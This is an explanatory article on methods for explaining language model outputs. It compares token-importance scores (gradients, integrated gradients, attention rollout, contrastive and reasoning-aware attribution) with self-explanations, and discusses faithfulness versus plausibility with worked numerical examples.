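# Explaining language model outputs: token-importance scores compared with asking the model

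## What token-importance scores and self-explanations are

A language model is a computer program that continues text. There are two common ways to look for the reason behind one of its outputs, such as a wrong answer or an odd label on a document. One is to compute a token-importance score for each piece of the input, which estimates how much that piece contributed to the output. The other is to ask the model, and its reply about its own output is called a self-explanation. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) recounts how research began mostly with scores and has since moved towards explanations in ordinary prose. Both methods are still used, and their results do not always agree.

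### How a language model produces an output

A language model predicts the next word from the words before it. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives the example "So long and thanks for", after which a model might assign "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33 and "your" 0.15, with the rest spread over the other words in its vocabulary. To generate text, the program picks a word according to these probabilities, adds it to the end and repeats the calculation. After "all" is added, the probability that "the" comes next rises to 0.77. A chatbot generates its replies the same way, because an answer is a likely continuation of a question, and further training on questions and instructions makes it more likely.

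The scored units are tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most English tokens are whole words, but in other languages the pieces tend to be smaller. For example, the German title of Einstein's paper on mass and energy has 12 words and 27 tokens. Scoring an input token by token therefore produces some scores for fragments that mean nothing alone.

The model cannot do arithmetic on letters, so it first replaces each token with an embedding, a list of numbers (thousands of them in a large model) that represents the token. The embeddings then pass through many layers of calculation. The model's parameters, the numbers that training has set, determine what each layer does; Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion of them. At the end the network produces one raw score for every token in its vocabulary. This raw score is the token's logit, and it can be any number, positive or negative. A function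 called softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

p(y) = exp(ℓ_y) / Σ_v exp(ℓ_v)

Here ℓ_y is the logit of token y and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Adding 1 to a token's logit multiplies its odds against any other single token by about 2.7.

The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its successive tokens, so it becomes tiny for long answers. Researchers usually work with its logarithm instead, because the tokens' log probabilities can be added. In the example, "all the" has a probability of 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. The natural log probabilities of the two tokens are −0.82 and −0.26, which sum to −1.08. A log probability of 0 means certainty, and lower values mean less likely text.

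The gradient measures how sensitive the output is to small changes in the input. For one output token and one input token, it lists how fast the output token's log probability changes as each number in the input token's embedding changes slightly. A single backward pass through the network computes these rates for every input token. A large gradient at a word means that tiny changes to its embedding would shift the output a lot. But people who ask whether a word mattered usually want to know what would happen if the word were absent, which is a bigger change. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) point out in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* that the gradient approximates the effect of this bigger change well only where the model's response is close to a straight line over the whole distance, and that a user handed a model may have no way to check this.

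Users can compute gradients only if they have enough access to the model. The maker of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, so users can run it on their own machines and read all its internal values, including embeddings, logits, gradients and attention weights, which set how much the calculation at one position draws on each of the others. A text-only service returns only the model's text. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) calls these white-box and black-box access, with degrees of grey-box access in between for services that release some internal numbers, such as probabilities. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) compares black-box access to crash-testing a car, and access to the weights to crash-testing it and then inspecting every component.

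Even log probabilities may be unavailable. A thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, reproduces the error that the GPT-5 series returned to users who requested them: "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models." Users of such a service can still delete a word from the prompt and run it again, or ask the model for an explanation. Open-weight models allow all of these options, so researchers can directly compare scores with self-explanations.

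### A film review, explained in two ways

Suppose the input is this short review:

> A dull plot and boring dialogue, but lovely photography.

The unfinished sentence "The sentiment of this review is" follows the review. Lecture slides from Stanford (2025) use this technique to label text by next-word prediction, where the label is the word the model gives the highest probability. Here that word is "negative", and the quantity to explain is its log probability.

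A token-importance map of the review might look like the table below. The numbers are invented and scaled so that the largest is 1. A positive score marks a word that raised the log probability of "negative", and a minus sign marks a word that lowered it.

| A | dull | plot | and | boring | dialogue | but | lovely | photography |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.85 | 0.12 | 0.03 | 1.00 | 0.09 | −0.06 | −0.48 | −0.07 |

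Software usually prints the text with darker shading on the high-scoring words, so the result is commonly called a "heat-map". An input of n tokens gets n scores, including scores for the comma and the full stop. The many methods for computing these scores differ in what a score means. Gradient saliency uses only the size of the gradient, so its scores are never negative. It would mark "lovely" as fairly important without showing that the word counted against the model's output.

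If we ask the model why it answered "negative", it might write that the review calls the plot dull and the dialogue boring, and that these criticisms outweigh the praise for the photography. *Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) reports similar replies from a model asked to label film reviews and explain the labels. One explanation cites the phrases "gorgeously elaborate" and "expanded vision" as signs of admiration. We can also ask for just a list of words. In an example from *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju, 2024), a model given "The movie was boring but visually ok" might name "boring".

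Both accounts of the invented review single out "dull" and "boring", but this agreement is less reassuring than it looks because the two are produced in quite different ways. The scores come from measuring the model as it produces the label, or as it runs again on altered input. The model generates the explanation in a separate round of next-token prediction, from an input containing the review, the label and the question "why?". A person who had never used the model could write the same explanation after reading the review and the label. A sensible self-explanation is therefore, on its own, little evidence that the label depended on the words it mentions.

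### Three questions in one "why"

"Why did the model answer 'negative'?" can be a question about the input, the network or its training. In *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) call research on these three questions feature attribution, component attribution and data attribution, respectively. They argue that the three share most of their mathematics, since in each a researcher removes something, takes a gradient or fits a simple linear model to the results. The three differ in whether they score parts of the input, parts of the network or training data.

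Feature attribution is the task of finding which parts of the input the output depended on. For the review, those would be mostly "dull" and "boring". Token-importance scores address only this task.

Component attribution is used to study how the network got from those words to the label. It assigns scores to parts of the model, such as single neurons or whole layers, and a researcher typically disturbs one part to see how the output changes. The results might show that a handful of components carried information from "boring" to the final position, where the model makes its prediction. Token scores don't show this. Bau Lab's *Week 7*, a set of course notes on attribution, explains that input attribution identifies what the model used but not how the model processed it. For example, a model that only counts unpleasant adjectives and one that keeps track of what each adjective describes could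 produce identical maps for the review above, but they would label "I expected a dull film and got a thrilling one" differently.

Data attribution methods try to identify the training text that gave the model its tendency to follow "dull" and "boring" with "negative". The most direct test is to remove a training example, retrain the model from scratch and compare the results, but this takes far too much compute for a large model, so researchers look for approximations. The method in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) creates two altered versions of the model, one by gradient descent and one by gradient ascent, and compares how well each predicts the training examples. Madsen and colleagues' model, Steerling-8B, only retrieves the training examples that most resemble an output in the model's internal representation, and they say explicitly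 that resemblance doesn't prove influence.

A self-explanation can make claims about both the input and the model's computation. For example, "The review calls the plot dull" describes the input, while "These criticisms outweigh the praise" implies that the network weighed the criticisms against the praise, which token-importance scores could not confirm or refute. Scores and self-explanations can therefore be compared fairly only on which words mattered or on how well each helps someone predict the model's behaviour.

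### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation can be convincing but wrong. Most later work relies on the distinction Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) drew in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* between plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. Nobody has an independent record of that process, so tests of faithfulness mostly check only whether the output depended on what the explanation names.

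Their example of plausibility without faithfulness is a system with a second component that generates explanations, trained on ones written by people. These explanations will read well, but nothing ties them to the reasons for the first component's decision. They worry most about cases like a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation to be the model's actual reasoning. In such cases, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome.

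Self-explanations are open to the same suspicion. Agarwal and colleagues give an example in which a model must say whether the sentence "David Silva took a throw in" is believable. When option B is "believable", the model picks B and explains that throw-ins are common in football and that a player like Silva could well take one. When the options are swapped, it picks B again, now meaning "not believable", and explains that goalkeepers or defenders usually take throws. Both explanations are fluent, but neither mentions the order of the options, which seems to have determined the answer. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) stresses that language models can give different answers to an identical prompt from one run to the next, so a single pair of runs can illustrate the problem, but testing for it takes many.

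The film review can also illustrate the reverse case, a faithful map that looks wrong. Suppose the map gave its highest score to "photography", and removing that word always changed the label. The map would be faithful, even though most readers would conclude that the scoring method was broken. It would also reveal the model's strange dependence on that word, which a more sensible-looking map would hide. This is why Jacovi and Goldberg want human judgement kept out of faithfulness tests altogether. A person who already knew what the model relied on would not need the explanation.

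A heat-map of token-importance scores marks some words as more relevant than others, and it can be wrong. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Its users would learn to trust the model when the map highlights content words, and they would make better decisions, even though the maps showed nothing about how the model worked. Helping people reach their goals, which Sun calls utility, is therefore separate from describing the model accurately.

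Faithfulness is a matter of degree. Any explanation short enough to read leaves out most of the computation, so a determined critic can always find an input on which it misleads. Jacovi and Goldberg concluded that researchers should measure how faithful an explanation is for a given model, task and kind of input, and ask whether that is enough for its intended use.

Recent work does not settle which of the two kinds of explanation is more reliable by that standard. *From Plausible to Actionable* argues that self-explanations are unlikely to reflect real introspection, because a language model has no access to the processes that generate its outputs. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that they help an observer predict what a model will do, and that for the best models they correct roughly a third of the predictions the observer would otherwise get wrong. Madsen and colleagues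 distrust both kinds when the model has not been trained to support them, because gradients describe changes too small to matter, deleting words can leave text unlike anything the model has seen, and written reasoning may not match the computation. The choice depends largely on what the user wants to know. Finding which word to change in the review to flip its label concerns only one input, but predicting how the model will label the next thousand reviews requires a rule, which a list of nine scores does not provide.

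## Choosing the output to explain and the pieces of input to score

In the film review, the output was a single word and the input was short enough to score word by word. Most outputs run to sentences or pages, so anyone explaining one has to decide which part to explain, what number should represent that part, which pieces of the input to score, and how to treat text the model wrote before that part. These decisions can change which words score highest, even with the same model and scoring method.

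### One token or a whole answer

The smallest target is one output token, represented by its logit, its probability or its log probability. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, ran an open-weight model on 120 questions and scored the prompt tokens with the same gradient-based method for each of these three numbers. The Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings match exactly and near 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.57 between the logit and log probability rankings, 0.62 between logit and probability, and 0.47 between probability and log probability.

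A token's probability, unlike its logit, depends on the logits of all the other tokens. Suppose a word in the prompt adds 2 to every logit, including that of "negative". The probability of "negative" doesn't change, so the prompt word looks important if the logit is being explained and irrelevant if the probability is. Probability and log probability also weigh changes differently. A fall from 0.02 to 0.01 is tiny as a probability, but as a log probability it is as large as a fall from 0.8 to 0.4.

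For an answer of several tokens, a common target is the average log probability. Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, write it as

S(x) = (1/L) Σ_t log p(y_t | x, y_1, …, y_{t−1})

where x is the input and y_1 to y_L are the tokens of the original answer. The answer stays the same throughout. To score a word by removal, we delete it from x and compute how likely the model now is to write the old answer. In the earlier example, "all the" had log probabilities of −0.82 and −0.26, which average −0.54. If deleting "thanks" from the prompt lowered the average to −1.54, "thanks" would score 1.

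Dividing by the answer length L does not change the ranking of words for one answer, but it stops long answers from producing larger scores than short ones. The calculation needs probabilities for the whole vocabulary. A service that lists only the few most likely tokens is not enough, because the original answer's tokens may drop off the list when an important sentence is removed.

An average over a whole answer also mixes the reasons for all its parts. If a summary contains one wrong date, the date is a better target to explain than the whole summary.

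### Why this word and not that one

A single token can also have several reasons behind it. *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (Yin and Neubig, 2022) gives the prompt "Can you stop the dog from", which GPT-2 continues with "barking". Ordinary scoring methods often give the top score to the word just before the prediction, here "from". This is reasonable because "from" calls for a verb ending in "-ing", but it doesn't explain why the model preferred "barking" to "crying" or "walking".

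They solve this by explaining the difference between the model's outputs for the actual token and for an alternative, which they call the foil. When we score an input word by removing it, its score is the fall in the model's output for the actual token minus the fall for the foil. The invented numbers below illustrate this. The first three columns give the fall in each verb's log probability when we remove a word, and a minus sign means the verb became more likely.

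| Word removed | barking | crying | walking | barking, not crying | barking, not walking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| stop | 1.2 | 1.0 | −0.6 | 0.2 | **1.8** |
| dog | 1.5 | −0.4 | 1.3 | **1.9** | 0.2 |
| from | **4.0** | 3.9 | 3.8 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

"From" has by far the largest effect on "barking", but it helps the other two verbs almost as much, so its score is close to zero in both contrasts. "Dog" explains why the verb was not "crying", and "stop" explains why it was not "walking". Yin and Neubig's real maps for GPT-2 show the same pattern. A contrast also removes the choice between logits and log probabilities, because the difference between two tokens is the same in both.

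Yin and Neubig tested the idea on pairs of sentences in which grammar determines which word is correct. In "Many teenagers were helping themselves", for example, "teenagers" rules out "herself". In both GPT-2 and a similar model, GPT-Neo, contrastive scores identified the deciding word better overall than ordinary scores, which did not always do better than random numbers. The advantage tended to be larger when the deciding word was further from the predicted word.

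The benefit to people was smaller. Ten graduate students in machine learning guessed which of two words GPT-2 had rated more likely, and were right 61.4% of the time without an explanation. Gradient-based scores (gradient multiplied by embedding) raised this to 64.0%, and their contrastive version raised it to 65.6%. With removal-based scores, accuracy was 63.1%, and with their contrastive version it was 64.6%. On sentences where GPT-2 had chosen wrongly, accuracy stayed close to chance with every kind of explanation.

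For a labelling task, the foil is obvious. In the film review it is "positive", and the contrast should lower the scores of words like "sentiment", which make both labels more likely. Free text has thousands of possible foils, and users have to know which one interests them.

### When the model returns only text

Without probabilities, users have to create their own number to explain. Monteiro Paes and colleagues do this in MExGen, a removal-based framework, by running the model on the altered input and measuring how closely the new output resembles the original.

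One of their diagrams illustrates the method with a short biography of Beyoncé and the question of where she was born. The original answer is "She was born and raised in Houston". When the passage about Houston is missing, the model replies that the answer is not in the context, and the similarity to the original answer is 0.01. Deleting only "and raised" yields "She was born in Houston", with a similarity of 0.4. The shorter answer answers the question just as well as the original, so the measure partly reflects wording.

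The table lists the five measures tested. The last two columns give the rank correlation between each measure's scores and those from average log probability, one for a small summarisation model on news articles and the other for a question-answering model on short passages.

| Measure | What it compares | News summaries | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | Tokens of the two texts, matched by their embeddings in context | 0.58 | 0.39 |
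| Embedding similarity | One embedding for each whole text | 0.58 | 0.37 |
| Entailment | The odds that one text implies the other | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| Summariser score | How readily a summarisation model turns the new output into the old one | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| BARTScore | Nearly the same, using the same summarisation model | 0.43 | 0.38 |

The five text measures agreed much better with one another (0.68 to 0.95) than any did with log probability. One likely reason is that deleting a piece of the input can make an answer much less probable without changing its wording, in which case the text measures show no effect.

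Monteiro Paes and colleagues recommend using log probabilities where they are available, because the resulting scores held up well on every measure used to test them. They recommend BERTScore as the closest substitute. In their survey of 88 machine-learning practitioners, 57% thought the BERTScore version explained the summaries better and 35% chose the log probability version. This is evidence that people find the BERTScore explanations more plausible, but not that those explanations are more faithful to the model.

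### The pieces of input

An input unit can be a token, a word, a phrase, a sentence or a whole passage. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) allows units of any of these sizes, covering the whole input or only the part of interest. Small units show which word mattered, but a ten-page document has thousands of them, and removal methods must run the model at least once for each. Monteiro Paes and colleagues compromise by scoring sentences first, then splitting only the highest-scoring few into phrases or words.

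One way to score a sentence is to remove it and measure the effect. Another is to score its tokens and combine those scores, but summing and averaging can rank the same pieces of text differently. Suppose that in a 20-token sentence, one token scores 1.0 and the rest score zero, while each token in a two-token heading scores 0.2. Summing ranks the sentence higher, 1.0 to 0.4, while averaging ranks the heading higher, 0.2 to 0.05.

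The sum of several token scores has a clear meaning only if the scoring method gives it one. In *DeltaTrace*, Liang, Wu and colleagues (2026) designed token scores that add up to the total change in log probability when all the scored tokens are masked, so a sentence's sum is its share of that change. Positive and negative scores can still cancel. In the film review, the words up to "dialogue" sum to 2.11 and the rest to −0.61, so a single score of 1.50 for the whole review would hide the effect of the praise.

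Some parts of a prompt may not be worth scoring. Chat models receive the user's words inside a template of special markers, often after a system prompt, which holds the operator's standing instructions. Monteiro Paes and colleagues leave template markers, system prompts and punctuation unscored, and in question answering they leave the question unscored too. These parts are never removed from the input. Excluding them from scoring has a large effect on a map that shows shares of a total. In Nguyen's experiment, the template markers received 36% of all attribution, much of it on the marker that opens the text, which carries no content. But a user who suspects that the system prompt caused an output has to score the system prompt.

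### Text the model has already written

Each generated word becomes input for the next, so Nguyen argues that token-importance scores for generated text have no fixed meaning until their author specifies an "attribution contract". The contract has five parts: the number being explained, what stays fixed, the output being explained, how the model generates text, and which pieces of input may receive a score.

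His example is a request to translate "The dog is black" into French, which the model answers with "Le chien est noir". There are at least three ways to explain the ending:

| Contract | Output explained | Pieces that can receive a score | Where the scores fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local next-token | "noir" | Prompt and "Le chien est" | Mostly "Le chien est" |
| Prompt-conditioned | "noir" | Prompt only | Mostly "black" |
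| Span-level | The whole translation | Prompt only | Spread according to the whole sentence |

Under the second contract, the method keeps "Le chien est" in the input at its real value but neither varies nor scores it. All three maps can be correct. Reading the first map as if it were the second is an error, which Nguyen calls the self-attribution fallacy.

When a summary contains an invented fact, a local map may put most of the weight on the summary's own preceding words. This doesn't rule out the source document as a cause of the error, because the model's recent words nearly always help to predict the next one. To find out which part of the document contributed, we need to score the document alone, with the summary so far held fixed. If the error came from the document, the right repair may be to a passage in it rather than to the way the model generates text.

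In the 120-question experiment, the model's own earlier words received 29% of the attribution under the local contract, the question 25% and the system prompt 10%. Holding the earlier words fixed redistributed their 29% and also reordered the prompt tokens. The new ranking correlated with the old one at only 0.63, and a little under half of the top five changed. These results come from one scoring method and answers of at most 16 tokens, so the exact shares may not carry over to long outputs.

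Tools can produce different score maps without any of them being wrong, because they may explain different outputs and score different pieces of input. According to Nguyen, the software packages Inseq and Captum typically explain the next token and can also score earlier output, while a method called ContextCite explains a whole answer and scores only the supplied context.

However, holding the earlier output fixed leaves out the input's indirect effects. French adjectives agree with their nouns, so the model wrote "noir" and not the feminine "noire" partly because it had already written "chien", and it wrote "chien" because of "dog". With "chien" fixed, the score for "dog" doesn't include this effect on "noir". The omission is slight in a four-word translation, but in a long chain of reasoning, most of the prompt's influence may pass through earlier output.

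### Tracing influence through the reasoning

*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, 2025) proposes CAGE, a method for recovering these indirect effects. It works on top of any method that can score the input's importance to a single prediction.

1. Score every earlier token, in the prompt and in the output, for its effect on each generated token. Put the results in a table with one row for each generated token. To work with sentences, average the scores over each pair of sentences.
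2. Replace negative scores with zero and divide each row by its sum, so that the row shows what share of the influence came from where. Call the resulting table A, with rows of zeros for the prompt.
3. Add up the influence along every path, direct or through intermediate text: Y = A + A² + A³ + …, which equals A(I − A)⁻¹, where I is the identity matrix. The sum comes to an end because influence only runs forward in the text.
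4. Add the rows of Y that belong to the output being explained, and read off the values for the prompt.

Suppose a problem has two statements: "Ana has 3 boxes of 12 pens" and "She gives away 6". The model writes "3 × 12 = 36" and then "36 − 6 = 30". Suppose also that 0.9 of the influence on the first step comes from the first statement and 0.1 from the second, while 0.1 of the influence on the final step comes from the first statement, 0.3 from the second and 0.6 from the first step.

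Direct attribution gives scores of 0.1 and 0.3, so the boxes of pens seem to matter a third as much as the gift. CAGE also passes the 0.6 back through the first step. The statement about the pens then gets 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.64, and the statement about the gift gets 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.36.

Walker and Ewetz compared CAGE with direct attribution on four open-weight models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, using five underlying scoring methods. In one test, they inserted irrelevant sentences into arithmetic problems and measured coverage, the fraction of relevant sentences that received between half and one and a half times an equal share of the attribution. CAGE did better in 17 of 20 comparisons, by 40% on average and 134% at most. Coverage rose from 0.19 to 0.44 with one removal method on Qwen 3 4B, but fell from 0.16 to 0.15 with Integrated Gradients, a gradient method, on Llama 3 8B. The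 test assumes that the model used every relevant sentence about equally.

A second set of tests avoids that assumption by deleting the top-scoring sentences and measuring how far the probability of the original output falls. CAGE did better in all 120 comparisons across three datasets, with average gains of 11% to 16%, though some margins were tiny.

The method's simplifications limit what its scores can show. A sentence that counted against the answer gets zero, because Walker and Ewetz found that allowing negative scores made the totals fluctuate and grow extremely large. Every row also sums to 1, so a word the model would have written regardless of the prompt still passes on a full share of influence.

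Later work suggests that the problem grows with the length of the reasoning. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability*, found that reasoning tokens received about 80% of the attribution for an answer, rising to over 90% as the reasoning got longer. With reasoning, the share of relevant input tokens ranked in the top tenth fell from 26% to below 10%. They considered CAGE too slow for long inputs and built FlashTrace, which scores a whole stretch of output in one pass, then repeats the pass for the reasoning that mattered most. *Tokengeist* (2026) applies the same idea to conversations with AI agents, tracing each turn back to earlier ones. On one benchmark, this raised the share of true sources found from 18% to 87% on average with two of its scoring methods.

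How much the model relies on the prompt also varies within a chain of thought. In *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) removed one unit at a time from the prompt or the reasoning and measured the effect on the average log probability of each later unit. Across four reasoning models, the prompt mattered most at the start, less as the reasoning developed, and then more again in the middle or late stages. They suspect the models were checking a provisional answer against the question at that point, but have not yet confirmed this.

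Liang and colleagues avoid tracing from step to step by making the reasoning part of the target. They sum the log probabilities of the reasoning, the answer and the token that ends the response, and explain the total. In the pens problem, masking the first statement may barely affect the probability of "30", because "36 − 6" remains in the reasoning, but it makes "3 × 12" much less likely, so the statement still scores highly. On six retrieval tasks with Qwen3-8B, their method recovered 6 to 24 percentage points more of the relevant text than FlashTrace. However, because the target includes all the reasoning, a prompt word can score highly for shaping a digression that had no effect on the answer.

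## Computing scores from gradients, attention and relevance propagation

After choosing a target and the input units, a user with an open-weight model can compute the scores from values inside the network. Most of these methods take little compute because they need only one forward pass, in which the model processes the input, and usually one backward pass, however many units the input has.

In the formulas below, F is the target, such as the logit of "negative" minus the logit of "positive", and x_i is the embedding of token i.

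### Gradient saliency and input times gradient

The backward pass produces a gradient g_i for each token, with as many numbers as the token's embedding. To get one score per token, we have to condense these numbers. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, use three formulas, where k runs over the positions in the embedding:

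- Gradient saliency, L1 version: Σ_k |g_ik|
- Gradient saliency, squared L2 version: Σ_k g_ik²
- Input times gradient: Σ_k x_ik g_ik

The table applies them to two words of the film review, with invented embeddings of only two numbers each.

| Token | Embedding | Gradient | L1 | Squared L2 | Input times gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| boring | (2, 1) | (0.3, −0.4) | 0.7 | 0.25 | 0.2 |
| lovely | (−1, 2) | (0.6, 0) | 0.6 | 0.36 | −0.6 |

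The two versions of gradient saliency rank the words differently. Input times gradient keeps the sign and estimates how much F would fall if the embedding shrank to zero, assuming the gradient stayed constant along the way.

That assumption fails when the function is flat at the input. An example is F = min(1, x₁ + x₂), where x₁ and x₂ could be the strength of "dull" and "boring" in a review. The output equals their sum up to 1, then stays at 1 however large the sum gets. At (1, 1) the sum is 2, so a small change to either input has no effect. Both gradients are therefore zero, and all three formulas give both inputs a score of zero, although the output would be 0 if both inputs were 0. A language model can behave like this when any one of several words in a prompt would be enough to produce the answer.

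Gradients in deep networks are also noisy, because they can change erratically between nearly identical inputs. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over several copies of the input with random noise added. But Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024) found in *AttnLRP* that this did not solve the problem in large transformers, the type of network behind nearly all current language models.

In *XAI for Transformers*, Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022) attribute the errors of input times gradient mainly to the attention heads and LayerNorm, a step that rescales each position's vector to a standard size. Doubling or halving the vector before this step doesn't change the result. Input times gradient extrapolates from the effect of shrinking the vector slightly, so it gives a score close to zero here, even though the model needs the vector.

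### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients gets around flat regions by measuring the gradient at many points on the way to the input. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced the method. The user first picks a baseline x′, an input meant to carry no information. The method then moves in a straight line from the baseline to the real input and averages the gradient along the way:

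IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

Here α is the fraction of the distance covered. The formula gives a score for each number in a token's embedding, and the token's score is the sum of these.

For min(1, x₁ + x₂) with the baseline (0, 0), the path to (1, 1) runs through the points (α, α). Each input has a gradient of 1 until α reaches 0.5, where the sum reaches 1, and a gradient of 0 after that. The average gradient is therefore 0.5. Each input changes by 1 along the path, so each scores 0.5 × 1 = 0.5.

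The two scores add up to 1, which is also the difference between the output at the input and the output at the baseline. This property holds in general, and Sundararajan and colleagues call it completeness:

Σ_i IG_i = F(x) − F(x′)

The software replaces the integral with an average over m points, each of which requires a forward and a backward pass. With five evenly spaced points in the example (α = 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1), only two have a gradient of 1, so each input scores 0.4 and the total is 0.8 instead of 1. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend checking the total and adding points if it is off. They found that 20 to 300 points usually brought it within 5%, but used 100 to 1,000 for a translation network. The check is well worth doing with as few points as the 16 that Huang and Chan (2026) used in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained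 Information*. They chose that number for models of 7 and 8 billion parameters as a compromise between stable scores and memory use.

Completeness also shows how much the scores depend on the baseline, since they explain the difference between two outputs. If we move the baseline in the example to (0, 1), the output there is already 1, so there is no difference to explain and both inputs score 0.

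For text, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline of all zeros, arguing that training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings. But the zero vector doesn't represent a word, and neither do most points between it and a real embedding, so most of the gradients are computed at inputs unlike anything in the model's training. Bau Lab's course notes list padding tokens, mask tokens and the average embedding as alternative baselines. They also recommend a 2024 variant, Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients, which replaces the straight line with a path that stays closer to real words.

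The choice of path also affects the scores. For min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3), again starting from (0, 0), x₁ is always the smaller input along the straight line and sets the output, so integrated gradients gives x₁ the full score of 1 and x₂ a score of 0. Another method switches the inputs from baseline to real value one at a time and averages over both orders, which gives each input 0.5. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring either answer is somewhat subjective.

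They nevertheless argued that the straight line was special because it was the only single path that always treats interchangeable inputs alike. Other researchers have since found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, repaired the argument by proving that integrated gradients is the only method that satisfies certain longer lists of conditions. These proofs do not show that the scores predict what happens when a word is missing. You, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*, tested this on film reviews with BERT, an older language model, and found a correlation close to zero between the scores and the effect of removing a word.

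### Attention weights and attention rollout

Attention weights need only a forward pass. In each layer, the model updates the vector at a position by mixing in "value" vectors from other positions. To set the proportions, it compares a query vector q from the current position with a key vector k_j from each position j it can draw on:

a_j = softmax(q·k_j / √d)

Here d is the length of the vectors. The weights a_j are positive and sum to 1, and the mixture is Σ_j a_j v_j, where v_j is the value vector. Llama-3.1-8B computes such a mixture in each of 1,024 attention heads spread over its layers, so there is no single attention map. A common choice is to average the weights over the last layer's heads and use those at the position that predicts the target token.

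An attention weight is therefore a share in a mixture, which can differ from the token's importance. A token with a large weight contributes little if its value vector is close to zero. By the later layers, the vector at "boring" also carries information from the words before it, so a high weight there may reflect an earlier word such as "dull". The weights also do not depend on the target, so the same map would have to account for both why the model preferred "negative" and why it gave "positive" any probability.

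Attention rollout tries to correct for the mixing between layers. Abnar and Zuidema (2020) proposed it in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*. Each layer adds its result to the vector it received, through what is called a residual connection, so part of every vector stays where it was. In the version used in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026), the residual connection counts for half:

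Â = 0.5 Ā + 0.5 I

Here Ā is a layer's attention matrix averaged over heads and I is the identity matrix. Multiplying these matrices from the last layer back to the first gives each input token's share.

Suppose a prompt has two tokens and the model has two layers. In the first layer, the second position gives a weight of 0.6 to the first token and 0.4 to itself. Averaging with the identity changes these weights to 0.3 and 0.7. In the second layer, the weights are 0.2 and 0.8, which become 0.1 and 0.9. The first token's rollout score is its direct contribution in the second layer, 0.1, plus its contribution through the second position, 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27. The total is 0.37, compared with 0.2 from the last layer's raw weights.

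Abnar and Zuidema also proposed attention flow, which treats the attention weights as pipe capacities and calculates the maximum flow from each token to the output. The computation required grows with the fourth power of the number of tokens, so doubling the prompt length multiplies it by 16. For rollout, it grows with the square.

Rollout still does not take the target into account, and as You and colleagues point out, it ignores the value vectors and the feed-forward networks, the layers of calculation that follow each attention step. It is also poorly suited to text generation. Abnar and Zuidema designed it for models that classify a whole text, and when *AtMan* (2023) adapted it to generative models, large false scores appeared at the last two patches of the images. The suspected cause was the causal mask, which stops each position from drawing on later ones. In *Layer-wise Target Propagation*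 (2026), Jantsch, Koh and colleagues ran removal tests on Llama-3.1-8B, and rollout did worse than a plain average of the attention weights on all three datasets.

### Is attention an explanation?

Researchers often presented attention maps as explanations until Jain and Wallace (2019) challenged the practice in *Attention is not Explanation*. They mostly studied an older design, recurrent networks with a single layer of attention. They compared the attention weights with gradients and with the effect of deleting each word. The attention weights correlated weakly and inconsistently with these two measures, which agreed fairly well with each other.

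Jain and Wallace then changed the attention weights and left the rest of the model alone. In one test, they shuffled the weights at random. In another, they searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but still produced nearly the same output, and they often found them. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) reproduces a case with the input "John travelled to the garden. Sandra travelled to the garden", where two very different sets of weights led to similar outputs. Jain and Wallace argued that if both sets fit the output equally well, it is hard to claim that the original set explains it.

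In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) objected that the search chose new weights separately for every input, without requiring that any trained model would produce them. They also argued that an explanation doesn't have to be the only possible one. As an alternative, they tested whether attention weights from a trained model helped a much simpler network classify the text. If the weights help, they must carry some information about which words matter.

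Both sides have a point, because they expected different things from an explanation. The swapped weights show that an attention map cannot be read as *the* reason for an output, but they don't show that the map is uninformative. For current language models, I think a simpler objection matters more, which Achtibat and colleagues also raise. Attention weights leave out the feed-forward networks, where much of a model's factual knowledge appears to be stored.

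### Layer-wise relevance propagation

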